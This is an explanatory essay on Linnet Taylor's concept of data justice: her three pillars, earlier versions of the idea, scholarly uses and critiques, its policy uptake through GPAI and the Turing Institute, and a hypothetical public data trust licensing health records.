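# Linnet Taylor's concept of data justice: its influence and its critics

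## What Taylor means by data justice, and how scholars took it up

Linnet Taylor is professor of international data governance at Tilburg University in the Netherlands. She trained in development studies and did her doctoral fieldwork in Ghana. In 2017 she published an account of "data justice" that researchers, policy bodies and campaigners have since taken up. By data justice she means fairness in how people appear in digital data, how that data represents them, and how governments and companies treat them based on it. The term also refers to a wider field of research and activism on data and social justice. That field is older than her article, and much of it does not use her framework.

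Taylor began from a disagreement between two groups of researchers who hardly talked to each other. From about 2005, mobile phones spread through lower-income countries, and people who had never filled in an official form started to leave records of their movements and purchases. This is called datafication, which means turning people's behaviour and circumstances into digital data that others can analyse and act on. As Taylor recalls in *Global Data Justice* (2019), an interview with Annika Richterich and Pablo Abend, development researchers were delighted. They could now study poverty or migration without going to the place, and a United Nations report of 2014 looked forward to "a world that counts". Many of these people had no birth certificate, land title or bank account, and phone data might at last make them visible.

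Surveillance researchers had spent years documenting what tends to happen to people once data makes them visible, but they worked mostly on rich countries, so the two literatures did not engage with each other. Taylor thought both made a valid point. She says that poor people do need to be counted, but that counting them this way is surveillance, which usually ends up serving control even though it need not. Anyone who objects to the US National Security Agency collecting their own data should hesitate before recommending similar collection for the poor. *Data justice and data solidarity* (Braun and Hummel, 2022) gives an example of this double standard from the 2014 West African Ebola outbreak. It cites McDonald's warning that people who put privacy first in high-income countries are quicker to call for data sharing in poorer ones, in this case of mobile network records.

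### The three pillars

In *What is data justice?* (2017), Taylor defined data justice as "fairness in the way people are made visible, represented and treated" because of the digital data they produce. She argued that a world that runs on data needs an idea of justice behind it, just as the rule of law does. She proposed three pillars of data justice, which are (in)visibility, (dis)engagement with technology, and antidiscrimination. Each combines a positive right, which entitles people to something, with a negative right, which protects them from something. The brackets in the first two names reflect this pairing.

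The first pillar concerns a person's presence in data. It has a positive side, representation, and a negative side, informational privacy. Representation means that a state should be able to count people it has never registered when it plans schools or hands out relief. Taylor told Richterich and Abend that people should be visible when the social contract reasonably requires it and when it benefits them. They should not have to become visible just because companies want to extract value from their everyday lives.

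(Dis)engagement with technology means that people should have more equal access to digital systems and a share in the benefits of data, but should also be free to stay away. Taylor's example is a school or a police force that insists on communicating through WhatsApp or Facebook. People cannot choose a different police force, and the messages feed a private company's data business. She therefore proposes that when people cannot choose whether to deal with an institution, dealing with it should not involve the commercial sale of their data.

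Antidiscrimination also has two sides, a power that people hold and protection from a harm. *Data Justice in Practice* (2022), a guide for software developers from the Alan Turing Institute in London, labels them "ability to challenge bias" and "preventing discrimination". Taylor's interviewers asked her whether the power to challenge bias depends on how well people understand data. She was wary of this idea. She answered that the markets in personal data are opaque by design, and that telling people to take responsibility for their own data diverts attention from the lack of effective regulation. If she is right, an individual's power to challenge bias will achieve little without the support of courts, regulators and campaigners.

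Estimating poverty from airtime purchases is a good case for applying all three of Taylor's pillars. In 2013 Gutierrez, Krings and Blondel proposed gauging a country's economic state from purchases of mobile phone credit, on the premise that what people spend on credit is related to what they earn. Taylor mentions the method only briefly, as an example of a proxy (something measurable that stands in for something that is not), but her pillars raise different questions about it.

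The first issue is visibility. A ministry with no recent household survey gets a poverty map, which shows as poor a district that no official has visited for years. This is useful, but the map covers phone customers, and the poorest household in the district may not own a phone. Taylor quotes the geographer Richard Shearmur, who writes that big data "are not about society, but about users and markets". The people who do appear on the map have unknowingly disclosed their poverty by buying credit to ring a relative, and nothing in the method itself keeps that inference inside the ministry.

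The second pillar concerns who benefits and who can refuse. The phone operator holds the records and may be able to sell the analysis, while its customers receive nothing. A fair arrangement would benefit the district, for example through the clinic or the cash transfers that the map was supposed to justify. It would also let people keep a phone without joining the study, and claim aid without owning a SIM card.

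Now suppose the ministry goes further and uses airtime to decide which households qualify for help. A trader who buys credit in bulk to resell it looks rich. A woman whose brother buys her credit for her may not show up at all. Taylor's demand at this point is about method: have the analysts checked their guesses against the truth, or is the technique still experimental? If it is experimental, they can claim less, and they have less reason to intervene in anyone's life. Someone whom the ministry turns away should be able to learn that airtime was the reason and to contest it. Better still, the ministry should not let an unchecked proxy decide in the first place. (There is an awkward consequence here. The usual cure for a bad proxy is more data about the same people, which costs them some of the privacy that the first pillar promised.)

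Taylor uses Aadhaar, India's national population database, to show where compulsion should stop. Aadhaar holds biometric records, and people use it to access welfare and other basic rights. Civil society organisations complained that companies could demand access to people's administrative records through it. Taylor quotes a passage from the Supreme Court's judgment of 26 September 2018, according to which tying biometric information to SIM cards "poses grave threats to individual privacy, liberty and autonomy" and a legitimate state aim does not justify disproportionate means. Taylor sees this as a dispute about legitimacy, meaning what a state may make its citizens reveal and to whom, although such disputes often reach the courts as data protection claims.

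The judgment illustrates the second pillar but cannot have been a source for it, since it came a year after the article. The quoted passage relies on proportionality, so a state could argue that its aim was important enough and its means mild enough. Taylor's rule allows no such balancing and forbids the sale of data if the citizen has no choice. Someone could therefore accept the court's reasoning and still find her rule too strict.

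In the 2019 interview Taylor calls the pillars a hypothesis, which her Global Data Justice project at Tilburg would use to organise fieldwork. The researchers would look in different regions for "moments of truth", when people notice that nobody is governing data adequately. Her examples from richer countries are Edward Snowden's disclosures about state surveillance and the misuse of personal data by the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. The team would compare what people say they want at such moments, and then bring the people affected into debate with developers and policymakers. The procedure draws substantially on the capabilities approach of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, who hold that justice concerns what people are really able to do and be.

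### Earlier versions of the idea

Others used the phrase "data justice" before Taylor. *Advancing Data Justice Research and Practice* (Leslie, Katell and colleagues, 2022), a literature review from the Turing Institute, finds three distinct proposals between 2014 and 2016 and credits Taylor with bringing them together.

Johnson (2014) wrote about open data, the publication of datasets for anyone to use. He argued for what he called information justice because the problems begin before anyone uses the data. Whoever designs a dataset decides which categories exist, and the people in it have to fit them. In *Data justice*, Dencik and Sanchez-Monedero (2022) describe this as the root of Taylor's concern with the power of data systems to discipline people. They also connect it to the paired rights to be seen and to withdraw from the database, which are central to her first pillar.

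Heeks and Renken, like Taylor, came from development research. Their 2016 paper argued that datafication affects communities differently, so justice has to vary from place to place, with human rights as a guide. It also objected that the debate concentrated on rich countries and lacked a global approach. Taylor wanted a global framework too, but she also objected that existing responses protected only negative rights. A privacy law can stop a company from misusing a farmer's records, but it doesn't give the farmer a right to be included in the records used to decide where a road goes. The positive halves of Taylor's pillars are meant to provide that right.

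The third version, from Dencik, Hintz and Cable, also appeared in 2016 and grew out of the Snowden affair. Public debate after the leaks had settled into security versus privacy, and the favoured remedies were encryption and digital rights campaigns. They wanted to connect data collection to wider struggles over social justice and to involve activists from outside the technology world. Of the early versions, theirs is the most detailed about who will bring about change.

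Taylor's main addition was a structure that combined the claim to be counted with the claim to be left alone. She aimed it at rules that could apply across borders, since the data market is global and the law is mostly national. She gave less space to political organisation. Dencik, Hintz and colleagues, the four researchers who run the Data Justice Lab at Cardiff University, reflect this difference in their *Introduction to the special issue on Data Justice* (2019). They place Taylor, with Heeks, among those who look for better principles of data governance, the rules and institutions that decide who may collect, use and profit from data. Other work in their survey concerns technology designed by the communities it affects, or the use of data in protest.

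The Cardiff authors also question whether data justice should be a goal at all. Data is so central to present-day capitalism, they write, that "data justice" could seem like an oxymoron, and making it a goal might legitimize arrangements that should end. On that view, it is better used as a form of critique. They acknowledge that others treat data justice as an ideal and use it to seek reforms. Taylor, with her pillars for "just governance of data", is one of these reformers.

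### What scholars did with the pillars

Leslie and colleagues list studies of data justice in Iranian policing, South African activism, Indigenous agriculture in Africa and humanitarian work in Nepal. The list is good evidence that the term spread, but weaker evidence that researchers adopted Taylor's framework, because they can write about data justice, and even cite her article, without using any of the framework's pillars.

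In humanitarian research, Mulder (2020) examined two locally led civic technology projects that tried to give people a voice in the response to Nepal's earthquake. She used a "data justice lens" to identify structural inequalities of resilience (who can prepare for a disaster and recover from it) and of risk (who is likely to be exposed to one). Her concern is similar to Taylor's, but the categories are her own. Masiero and Das did something similar in development research. They interviewed people who depend on India's subsidised food system about the arrival of Aadhaar, the database that Taylor uses as an illustration. Dencik and colleagues report that Masiero and Das found three kinds of data injustice, which they called legal, design-related and informational, none of which had existed before datafication. *Data science research in sub-Saharan Africa* (2023) also offers data justice as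 a way to view the ethical problems of health and development data in Africa.

Scholars in other fields also often cite Taylor without applying her framework. Redden's *Data justice* (2025), a chapter for criminologists, mentions her in one sentence, for her attention to social context and to the ability to opt out. Its main material, on predictive policing and risk scores in the courts, comes from the Cardiff lab and investigative journalism. In medicine, *Refined Exclusion in Medical AI*, by Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), describes data justice much as Taylor defines it, as examining whose experiences data systems make visible and how those systems represent and treat people. Lee and colleagues then set out three dimensions of their own. The distributional dimension covers who is in the data, the procedural one how people produced and documented it, and the substantive one what happens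 to patients when a hospital uses the system. These lead to practical decisions, such as restricting or retiring a diagnostic model that has too little evidence behind it for some group of patients. Lee and colleagues are concerned about patients missing from the data, but they omit the negative half of Taylor's first two pillars, since none of their dimensions is a right to stay out of the data.

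Some scholars keep Taylor's three pillars but use them for a different purpose. In *What is 'data justice'?* (2019), the education researchers at Data Smart Schools set out the pillars and conclude that data justice points to issues requiring "protest, confrontation, disobedience and disruption", since neither markets nor better regulation is likely to solve them. That conclusion fairly represents one wing of the field but fits poorly with Taylor, who said in the same year that naming and shaming was not her objective and that she wanted an engaged dialogue with developers and policymakers.

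*User Perception of Smart Home Surveillance Among Adults Aged 50 Years and Older* (2024) stays closer to Taylor's intentions. It reviews research on home monitoring devices, some of which let companies infer things about residents' health. The reviewers list the pillars and recommend the framework as a way to use such technology without taking further power away from the people it monitors. They use the pillars as advice on how to regulate, not as a way to sort their evidence.

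The framework was bound to find readers in critical data studies, which treats data as a product of power and politics rather than a neutral record, because Taylor already worked in that field. In a 2016 dialogue with Craig Dalton and Jim Thatcher, she had discussed a "big data divide", in which people in wealthy places generate far more data than people in poor ones, so any picture built from it is more detailed for the rich. Dencik and Sanchez-Monedero also see some of her pillars being taken up in debates on data governance. They point to data trusts, in which an independent intermediary looks after people's data on their behalf, and data commons, which let people share data for a social benefit. Both clearly resemble her pillar of (dis)engagement, but this resemblance is the only evidence of influence that Dencik and Sanchez-Monedero offer, and people who want control over data could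 have arrived at trusts without reading Taylor.

Taylor developed the idea further in 2020, when she edited *Data Justice and COVID-19* with Gargi Sharma, Aaron Martin and Shazade Jameson. The book examines how the rush to deploy digital technology against the pandemic was affecting data governance. *Book review* (2020), from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), describes a 306-page collection of 38 essays, 28 of them "dispatches", written in real time during the first wave. The collection resembles the first stage of the method Taylor had described a year earlier, which is to catch moments of truth as they happen.

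The other direction was a criticism of data ethics as companies practise it, which Taylor wrote with Lina Dencik of the Cardiff lab. Dencik and Sanchez-Monedero count it among the works that fault data ethics for reducing large problems to individual moral judgements, or to procedural safeguards that leave existing power in place. In the airtime case, an ethics board at the phone company could approve the poverty map after checking that the records were anonymous and the error rates were even, without considering whether the company should hold that power over its customers at all. Taylor had offered her own framework in 2017 as a way to find "ethical paths through a datafying world", so she was not rejecting ethics as such.

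Braun and Hummel make the fullest use of the pillars, which they bring into AI ethics. They object that AI guidelines tend to treat justice and fairness as the same thing. The European Union's expert group on AI, for instance, replaced justice with fairness when it adapted the four classic principles of medical ethics. Braun and Hummel argue that a procedure can be fair in that sense and still oppress people or fail to respect them. They turn to Taylor for a broader concept of justice. This is slightly odd, since her definition begins with the word "fairness", but they read her version of fairness as more demanding.

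They then go through the pillars in turn. On (in)visibility, they ask what equal visibility would look like for different groups, and they doubt that criteria and standards can bring marginalised people into view unless somebody also takes up their claims. On antidiscrimination, they argue that people need concrete means to stop systems such as facial recognition that routinely misclassifies people who are not white, and hiring or credit software that disadvantages applicants who are not men. They conclude that even a complete account of data justice would need to add what they call data solidarity, a commitment to remedy the injustices that people experience through data.

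Braun and Hummel find (dis)engagement the most difficult. Taylor wants people to control the terms on which they deal with data markets, but one person's control can prevent another from benefiting. Strict privacy for some may delay research that would help many, and generous data sharing may help a community while harming a few of its members. Braun and Hummel argue that starting from people's needs instead of their rights, as Taylor prefers, does not remove the difficulty, because needs also compete and someone still has to decide whose to meet and how.

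## Does the concept rest on a clear idea of justice?

Taylor's own view is that the people affected should decide by arguing it out in public. She takes this from Sen, who holds that a just society uses "public reasoning" to create the conditions for people to realise their capabilities, such as being healthy, educated or politically recognised. A capability is different from a resource. Two farmers may have equal resources, with the same phone and the same right to see their land records, but if only one of them can read, only that one has the capability to use the records to fight an eviction.

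CORDIS, the European Union's database of the research it funds, outlines the plan for Taylor's project. Her team would use Sen's approach to describe three kinds of freedom, one for each pillar, and would then test and revise the framework in debates at nine locations around the world. Taylor explained in the 2019 interview that the team would turn to philosophy, political economy and law only after the fieldwork, to find ideas that could turn the findings into directions for governance.

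There are good reasons for this order. Taylor noticed that China's Social Credit System caused much anxiety in the West but, according to reports at the time, considerably less in China. A theory written in Tilburg might have taken the Western reaction as the correct one. The Turing Institute's *Advancing data justice research and practice interim report* finds that the field's early research mostly relied on Anglo-European ideas. Taylor had also seen European-style data protection laws spread to countries with little means of enforcing them.

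Taylor went further and warned that the greatest obstacle to data justice may be people's confidence that they have already solved the problem. She argued that the problem keeps changing along with society, and that someone may turn a technology people now welcome against them once it becomes valuable enough. Sen offers some support for working without a finished theory. As Dencik explains in *‘Rescuing’ data justice* (2025), Sen thinks a theory of justice must help people judge how to reduce injustice, and that describing a perfectly just society is not enough to do this. For example, people could see that slavery had to end without agreeing on what an ideal society looks like.

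### When people disagree about being counted

The difficulty comes when two claims that Taylor recognises conflict with each other. She mentions researchers who try to identify undocumented workers from the traces their phones leave, and she points out that most of the consequences of being identified do not serve these workers' needs as they see them. Her position is clear enough if the border police want the analysis, but less so if a labour inspectorate wants it to find farms that pay less than the legal wage. Some workers might want an inspector to come, while others on the same farm might fear losing their jobs and prefer to stay hidden, but the analysis would expose them all.

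Both groups can appeal to the first pillar, one to representation and the other to privacy. Taylor's test is that people should be visible when the social contract reasonably requires it and when they benefit. This doesn't settle the matter, because the map benefits some people and endangers others. It is also disputed whether undocumented workers are part of the social contract. Sen would leave the question to public reasoning, but people in hiding can hardly take part in public discussion. Taylor acknowledged in 2019 that there were no good answers yet to how privacy and autonomy should be weighed against food and shelter.

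This objection applies to Taylor's own framework as well as the wider field. Taylor does not say so in the interview, but one could reply that constitutions also protect both privacy and free speech without ranking them, and nobody concludes that they rest on no idea of justice. Her framework already rules some things out, such as the commercial sale of data from people who had no choice about giving it, and it can leave the remaining conflicts to judgement. This reply only partly succeeds, because a research project that organises debates lacks a constitutional court's authority to settle them.

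Taylor cites both Sen and Nussbaum for the capabilities approach, but the two disagree about how to decide which capabilities matter. Nussbaum lists central capabilities and wants every state to secure a minimum of each, while Sen refuses to fix a list and leaves the choice to public debate. Nussbaum's version would give Taylor a firmer answer in some cases, since a state that pushes a person below the minimum wrongs that person whatever others gain, but it would also mean telling people in the nine locations in advance what they ought to value.

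Philosophers who side with John Rawls prefer to measure resources, partly because anyone can check who received what. To learn what people can really do with their resources, a government has to know about their health, education and family circumstances. This is awkward for an idea of data justice, because judging justice by capabilities requires collecting more data about people. Defenders of capabilities answer that measuring only resources misses the disadvantages of disabled and marginalised people, as it did with the farmer who could not read. In Taylor's defence, one could add that fieldwork with a few willing people can reveal a lack of capabilities without a record of what everyone is able to do.

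Other scholars have tried to say more exactly when counting people is legitimate. In *Towards a political theory of data justice*, Kwok and Chan (2021) argue that a state may collect data when the market fails to supply something the public needs, when the data protects basic rights, or when it deepens democracy. The state must also be transparent, accountable and fair, and have democratic legitimacy. Their discussion of basic rights comes closest to a rule for Taylor's conflict. The state has a strong claim to collect data it needs to provide essential goods such as physical security and subsistence, and a weaker one when officials merely want to influence behaviour outside an emergency.

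They illustrate this with Finland's response to COVID-19. The mobile operator Telia already had an anonymised data product that showed how the population moved, so officials could quickly see the effect of closing the borders of the capital region. But Telia had designed it for particular questions, and officials could not always use it to answer new ones. Kwok and Chan conclude that governments should design and collect such data well before a crisis. Their position is clearer than Taylor's, though it also gives the state a reason to watch people even in normal times. They trust the state more than companies because citizens of a democracy can control it more easily, but a farm worker who is not a citizen has little of that control.

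An essay on the site Transformative Private Law draws instead on the philosopher Rainer Forst, for whom justice means opposing arbitrary rule and domination. For Forst the basic question is "not what you have but how you are treated". He argues that people must have an equal say in the rules that govern them before they can fairly decide who gets what. On this basis, the essay criticises EU data law for letting powerful companies set the terms of access through contracts that the other side has little chance to influence.

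Forst's theory suits Taylor's definition, which includes how others treat people, and it identifies a problem that the capabilities approach can miss. If a ministry secretly scored every family and then gave each the schooling and medical care it needed, the families' capabilities might grow, but they would still live under a ministry that owed them no explanation. In the farm example, the theory would require the inspectorate to justify its map to the workers before making it. The workers could still disagree, and the essay concedes that members of a group may fail to settle their differences.

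### What, who and how

The political philosopher Nancy Fraser has an explanation for why such theories are hard to compare. In an ordinary dispute, both sides agree on what justice concerns, who is owed it, and how to settle disputes about it. When an employer and a union argue over overtime pay, for example, they agree that the subject is money, that the company's employees have the claim, and that a labour court can decide. Fraser calls it "abnormal justice" when people also disagree about these questions, and globalisation is one of her examples.

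Dencik and Sanchez-Monedero apply the questions to data and find no agreement on any of them. A claim about data may concern who gets a share of it as a resource, what others infer from it, or how people came to produce it. The Data Justice Project, a research programme led by Dencik, points out that a theory concerned only with distributing data like any other good would leave out the power that comes from sorting people and predicting their behaviour. It is also unclear who has a claim, since data crosses borders and information about one person affects how institutions treat others. Courts and governments may no longer be adequate for settling disputes, and technology companies increasingly perform governing functions.

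In the case of the airtime poverty map, the phone company's customers might want a share of the profit, an accurate picture of their district, or no map at all. A neighbour without a phone also has a stake, since her poverty may be missing from the map. If the company is based abroad, it isn't obvious which country's regulator should hear her complaint.

The criticism is aimed at the field as a whole and is accurate about it, but Taylor has at least provisional answers to the first two questions. Her pillars set out what is at stake, and she wants a framework that covers everyone. Her answer to the third is public debate, without an institution to decide. The disagreement about justice has practical consequences here, even if governments can make tax systems fairer without philosophers agreeing on justice in taxation. A legislator would get nearly opposite advice from Kwok and Chan and from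 Dencik. Kwok and Chan use data justice to defend data collection by the state, while Dencik recommends the work of the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a community group in the United States that wants to dismantle the institutions behind harmful algorithms.

### Individual remedies for collective harms

Dencik argues that, while the question has stayed open, governments, companies and campaigners have translated claims about justice into individual rights and market remedies. Her evidence comes mainly from Europe. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives people rights over information about themselves and usually turns disputes about justice into disputes about data protection. The EU's AI Act focuses on risks from technical features such as bias and opacity, so the favoured remedies are impact assessments and corrected algorithms, sometimes with further data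 collection. Dencik thinks these measures also help make a European data market look legitimate.

Individual remedies are inadequate because data about some people affects others. An insurer may learn from customers who agreed to share their health records that people in a certain district fall ill early, and then raise its prices for everyone there, including those who refused. The customers' consent was valid, but their neighbours can't withdraw consent they never gave. Following the legal scholar Salomé Viljoen, Dencik concludes that democratic institutions have to deal with these effects at the level of whole populations.

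Dencik's title refers to the Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen, who wanted to "rescue" justice from Rawls. Rawls applied his principles mainly to public institutions. Cohen objected that justice also concerns how people treat one another in the rest of their lives, so fair public rules are not enough. For Dencik, this means that a company could obey every data law and still take unfair advantage of the people whose data it holds. She also draws on two feminist thinkers. Iris Marion Young drew attention to the social structures that shape people's choices, and Fraser argued that people suffer from a lack of recognition and political representation as well as a lack of money.

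She proposes "collectivity", which means that people should confront data systems together, starting from the injustices they already experience. Her best practical example is works councils and laws on worker participation, which are common in Sweden and Germany. She cites research showing that they leave employees better equipped to deal with such systems than employees elsewhere. But these institutions are much older than data justice, so the example is better evidence for organised labour than for any new theory.

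Most of this criticism applies to lawmakers, companies and NGOs, and Taylor shares much of it. In 2019 she compared fixing one data injustice at a time to a game of whack-a-mole, and said policymakers pay more attention to data protection as a way to shape markets than to protect people. Dencik also draws on Sen's work for her own critique. Taylor's pillars are vulnerable in one respect, because they mostly describe individual freedoms. *Governing artificial intelligence means governing data* (Taylor, de Souza and colleagues, 2025) recasts them as four benchmarks: public infrastructure and public goods; inclusiveness; contestability and accountability; and global responsibility. The benchmarks assess institutions, so they meet Dencik's objection better than the pillars do. Neither the benchmarks nor collectivity would settle the dispute on the farm, where the workers are already a collective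 and still disagree.

### What justice adds to human rights

A Dutch court case raises the question of whether anyone needs a separate concept of data justice. NGOs challenged SyRI, a data-driven system that the Dutch authorities used to look for welfare fraud, and won on the ground that it infringed human rights. Their winning argument did not depend on a theory of data justice. Dencik notes that the ruling also helped human rights groups to demand broader assessments of AI systems than data protection law requires.

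Dencik answers that human rights work has traditionally favoured individual civil and political rights over social and economic ones. In European debates about data, she writes, privacy and free expression have tended to take precedence over racism and poverty. Suppose the Dutch government had replaced SyRI with a transparent system that had proper privacy safeguards but still looked for fraud only among people on benefits. A privacy claim would be of little use against it. Someone concerned with justice could still object that the state was looking for the mistakes of the poor while ignoring those of the rich.

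Taylor does not discuss SyRI in the interview, but her framework suggests another addition. The same government records might identify people who are entitled to a benefit and have never claimed it. A judgment that stops a system does not help them, but the positive half of her first pillar gives them a claim to be identified.

A human rights lawyer could make the strong reply that international law already contains a right to social security, and that the real problem is how seldom anyone enforces it. If so, "justice" adds little to the full list of human rights and is mainly useful for deciding which neglected rights to fight for. The NGOs could challenge SyRI in court because they had a legal right to invoke, which data justice does not yet provide.

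### People who cannot leave or complain

Lawsuits and public debates work only if people are free to use them. In *The politics of data justice*, Akbari (2024) argues that many participatory remedies offer only a choice between "exit" and "voice", terms she takes from Albert Hirschman. Exit means leaving, for example by opting out of a database, and voice means staying and trying to change things, for example through a public consultation. Akbari objects that such remedies assume a universal individual whose decisions are unaffected by datafication. She also finds little discussion of what participation could mean in authoritarian states. She thinks datafication dehumanises people in a way that the usual language of privacy, data protection and digital harm cannot adequately describe.

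Akbari criticizes the field, but the argument also applies to Taylor, whose second pillar includes a right to exit and whose nine debates give people a voice. Her ban on selling data that people had no choice about providing partly answers the criticism, because it would bind a school or police force even if nobody left or complained. Under an authoritarian government, though, it is hard to see who would enforce the ban.

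Taylor's method has a related weakness. If people in China express little anxiety about the Social Credit System, they may approve of it, they may be careful about what they tell a researcher, or they may have adjusted their expectations to what they can get. Sen himself stressed this last possibility when he argued against judging people's welfare by their satisfaction. Because Taylor's project starts from people's "subjective needs", it needs some way to tell these cases apart. She does say, citing the Brazilian educator Paulo Freire, that education can help people articulate their own choices. Akbari's remedy, a liberating education for the oppressed, also draws on Freire, so the two are closer on this point than the criticism suggests.

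People can still participate under such governments, but in a different way. In *Spatial|Data Justice*, on resistance to Iran's morality police, Akbari presents "small data" projects as one way to resist big data systems, especially in undemocratic countries. This is quite different from the dialogue with policymakers that Taylor wants, since people trying to avoid the police have good reason not to share their data with the state.

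Crooks, a researcher at the University of California, Irvine, objects to how much inquiry the field does. He writes that critical data studies has put describing injustice ahead of undoing it, and that it often neglects race. He thinks researchers already know whom these systems will harm in public services, because the people concerned have told them. His target is the field, but his objection also counts against Taylor's plan to spend years collecting moments of truth before proposing rules. His argument is strongest where communities have already made their demands, as many have in the United States. It applies less well to the farm workers, who would give an inspector two different answers.

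## How policy bodies and NGOs use the concept, and whether it works in practice

Several policy bodies have tried to turn data justice into advice that civil servants and software developers could follow. The largest attempt began in 2021, when the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) chose the Alan Turing Institute to lead a project on data justice. Fourteen governments and the European Union had founded GPAI a year earlier. CEIMIA, a centre of expertise on AI in Montréal, commissioned the work with GPAI's working group on data governance. The group wanted practical guidance for policymakers, developers and users, and planned to pilot it with partners across the Global South (GPAI, 2021).

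The twelve partners were AfroLeadership, CIPESA, CIPIT and WOUGNET in Africa; GobLab UAI, ITS Rio and Internet Bolivia in Latin America; and the Digital Empowerment Foundation, Digital Natives Academy, Digital Rights Foundation, Open Data China and EngageMedia in Asia and the Pacific. They evaluated draft guidelines and reported on what data justice might mean where they worked. For example, EngageMedia's *Data Justice in Indonesia and the Philippines* describes how campaigners, technology groups and affected communities in the two countries understand the term. With extra money from the UK government, the project grew to more than 120 interviews and 12 workshops on five continents, according to AI Standards Hub's *Advancing data justice*.

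### From three pillars to six

The Turing team explains Taylor's framework but bases its guidance on a different one. Its guide for developers, *Data Justice in Practice*, includes a diagram of her three pillars that changes "(in)visibility" to "visibility" but keeps privacy and the freedom to refuse technology.

In the project's literature review, Leslie and colleagues credit a "first wave" of research, from Taylor's project at Tilburg and the Cardiff lab, with moving the debate from privacy towards inequality and exploitation. They wanted something broader because, in their view, this research defined both the problems and the possible remedies in Anglo-European academic terms. It neglected, for instance, Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which people become who they are through their relations with others. They also report a criticism that close attention to surveillance and data markets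 can hide older causes of injustice, such as colonial rule and racism.

This criticism is only partly fair to Taylor. Her theory of justice does come from two scholars who made their careers in British and American universities, but one of them, Sen, bases part of his argument on a distinction between two Sanskrit words for justice. Leslie and colleagues themselves cite her 2019 work as a call for a more global and intercultural approach. They also admit that a project run from a Western institute may repeat the fault it is meant to correct.

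Their six pillars are power, equity, access, identity, participation and knowledge. They developed these partly from an online survey to which all 12 partners contributed. The guide turns each pillar into questions for developers to ask at every stage of a project, from planning to monitoring the finished system. For the airtime poverty map, a developer might ask under "power" who could stop the project, and under "identity" whether the map's idea of a household matches how people in the district live.

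These questions are useful, but they require less of a developer than Taylor's pillars do. None of the six is named for a right to stay out of the data. Privacy appears in a separate list of principles for responsible innovation, alongside safety and explainability. Taylor's rule against selling data that people had no choice about providing would forbid certain contracts. A developer could answer a question about power thoughtfully and still sign one of them.

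### What became of the guides

The Turing team published a draft of the developers' guide for consultation. In 2022, GPAI issued three final guides, for developers, policymakers and affected communities. Each has a notice that it gives the personal opinions of the experts involved and does not necessarily reflect the views of GPAI or its members. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, now hosts *Data Justice in Practice* on its AI policy website.

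*A Primer on Data and Social Justice* (Howson and Gillwald, 2022) draws extensively on the project's material, and the Alan Turing Institute teaches from the same material in an online course, *Widening approaches to data justice research and practice*. But the project's own page, CEIMIA's *Data for Artificial Intelligence*, lists nine publications without naming a government that has adopted any of them.

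In November 2022, after the guides had appeared in draft, GPAI also published *Data Justice Policy Brief*, in which Gilwald, Howson and colleagues (2022) still saw a need to "bridge the gap" between theory and practice. They offer ten recommendations and concentrate on economic power. They start from the fact that many people can use a dataset at once without using it up. A regulator therefore has to decide whom to exclude, and current rules do this mainly for personal data. In one of their examples, a ride-hailing driver's ratings determine future work. The driver cannot take the ratings to another platform and so has little power to leave, and no privacy rule solves that. The brief cites Taylor's 2017 article as one of several works that advanced the concept, but it relies more on research about who owns and profits from data.

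### The four benchmarks

Taylor's own team had a more direct route to lawmakers, because the European Parliament's technology assessment panel, STOA, asked it for a study of the EU's AI Act, Data Governance Act and Data Act. *Governing data and artificial intelligence for all* (Lopez Solano, Martin and colleagues, including Taylor, 2022) restates the three pillars and derives four benchmarks from them. According to a notice in the study, the team alone is responsible for its content, which should not be taken as the Parliament's position.

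The 2022 restatement changes the third pillar from discrimination, its subject in 2017, to who is responsible for preventing harm. The study argues that governments must protect people because people cannot see where their data goes or how others use it to judge them. People should still be able to make claims, but their safety should not depend on doing so.

To meet the benchmark of public infrastructure and public goods, an arrangement must mainly benefit the public and keep public services intact. The study's cautionary example is South Africa, which in 2012 put a private company, CPS, in charge of its welfare payments. CPS sent people on benefits deceptive offers from a subsidiary and left many of them destitute. The state could not easily fix this because it had come to depend on the company's system.

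Inclusiveness means taking into account everyone a system affects, such as migrants, criminal suspects and people on welfare. It also means recognising that some people are less able to claim their rights. A complaints procedure open to everyone would still not be inclusive if only people with lawyers could use it in practice.

An arrangement meets the benchmark of contestability and accountability if it is designed with disagreement in mind, lets people refuse, and gives them a way to seek redress. The study applies this test to emotion recognition, software that claims to read feelings from faces. The draft AI Act relied mainly on telling people about such software so that they could "step back". A job applicant who steps back loses the chance of the job, so the study considers applicants' consent forced.

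Global responsibility concerns the effects of EU rules elsewhere. When WhatsApp changed its privacy policy in 2021, EU law let Europeans opt out of sharing data with Facebook, but Indians could not opt out. India's government cited the European treatment when it complained. The study concludes that the EU should consider what its rules make possible in other countries, but should not present them as a template for everyone.

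These were tests for EU policy in 2022. In their 2025 article, Taylor and colleagues present them as a reformulation of the whole agenda Taylor set out in 2017, and use them to assess six ways of governing data, including cooperatives, Indigenous data sovereignty and public data trusts.

### A hypothetical test: licensing health records

In a public data trust, a public institution manages data on behalf of the people the data describes. Barcelona's city government popularised the idea with a digital plan in 2018, but such trusts are still mostly pilots. Suppose a national health service puts its patients' records, with the names removed, into such a trust. The trust licenses the records to a company, which uses them to train an AI model to detect early kidney disease. The company pays a fee and keeps the model.

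The main public goods question is what the health service gets back. If the company can later charge hospitals whatever it likes, the public will have supplied the data and then paid for the result. The trust could demand free use for public hospitals, or require the company to do the training on public computers so that the records never leave them. But Lopez Solano and colleagues point out that public trusts may struggle to pay for their own infrastructure. If a trust depended on licence fees, it would have a reason to approve licences.

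Inclusiveness draws attention to people who are missing from the records or have reason to fear being in them. An undocumented migrant may avoid hospitals because she expects the immigration authorities to see her file, and the model might then work badly for people like her. The trust could bar the authorities from the data and make the company test the model on groups with few records, which would cost money and delay the tool.

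Patients' ability to object depends heavily on timing. A patient can withdraw her record before training starts, but a company cannot easily remove the record's influence from a finished model. Withdrawing also doesn't protect her from the model's effects, since her hospital may still use it on her. The trust would therefore need to let patients object as a group before it grants a licence, and have the power to suspend the licence later.

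The last benchmark concerns the model's use abroad. The company might sell the model to hospitals in a country whose population differs from the one in the records, so the licence could require local testing first. The trust's lawyers would also have to remember that other governments may copy their contract.

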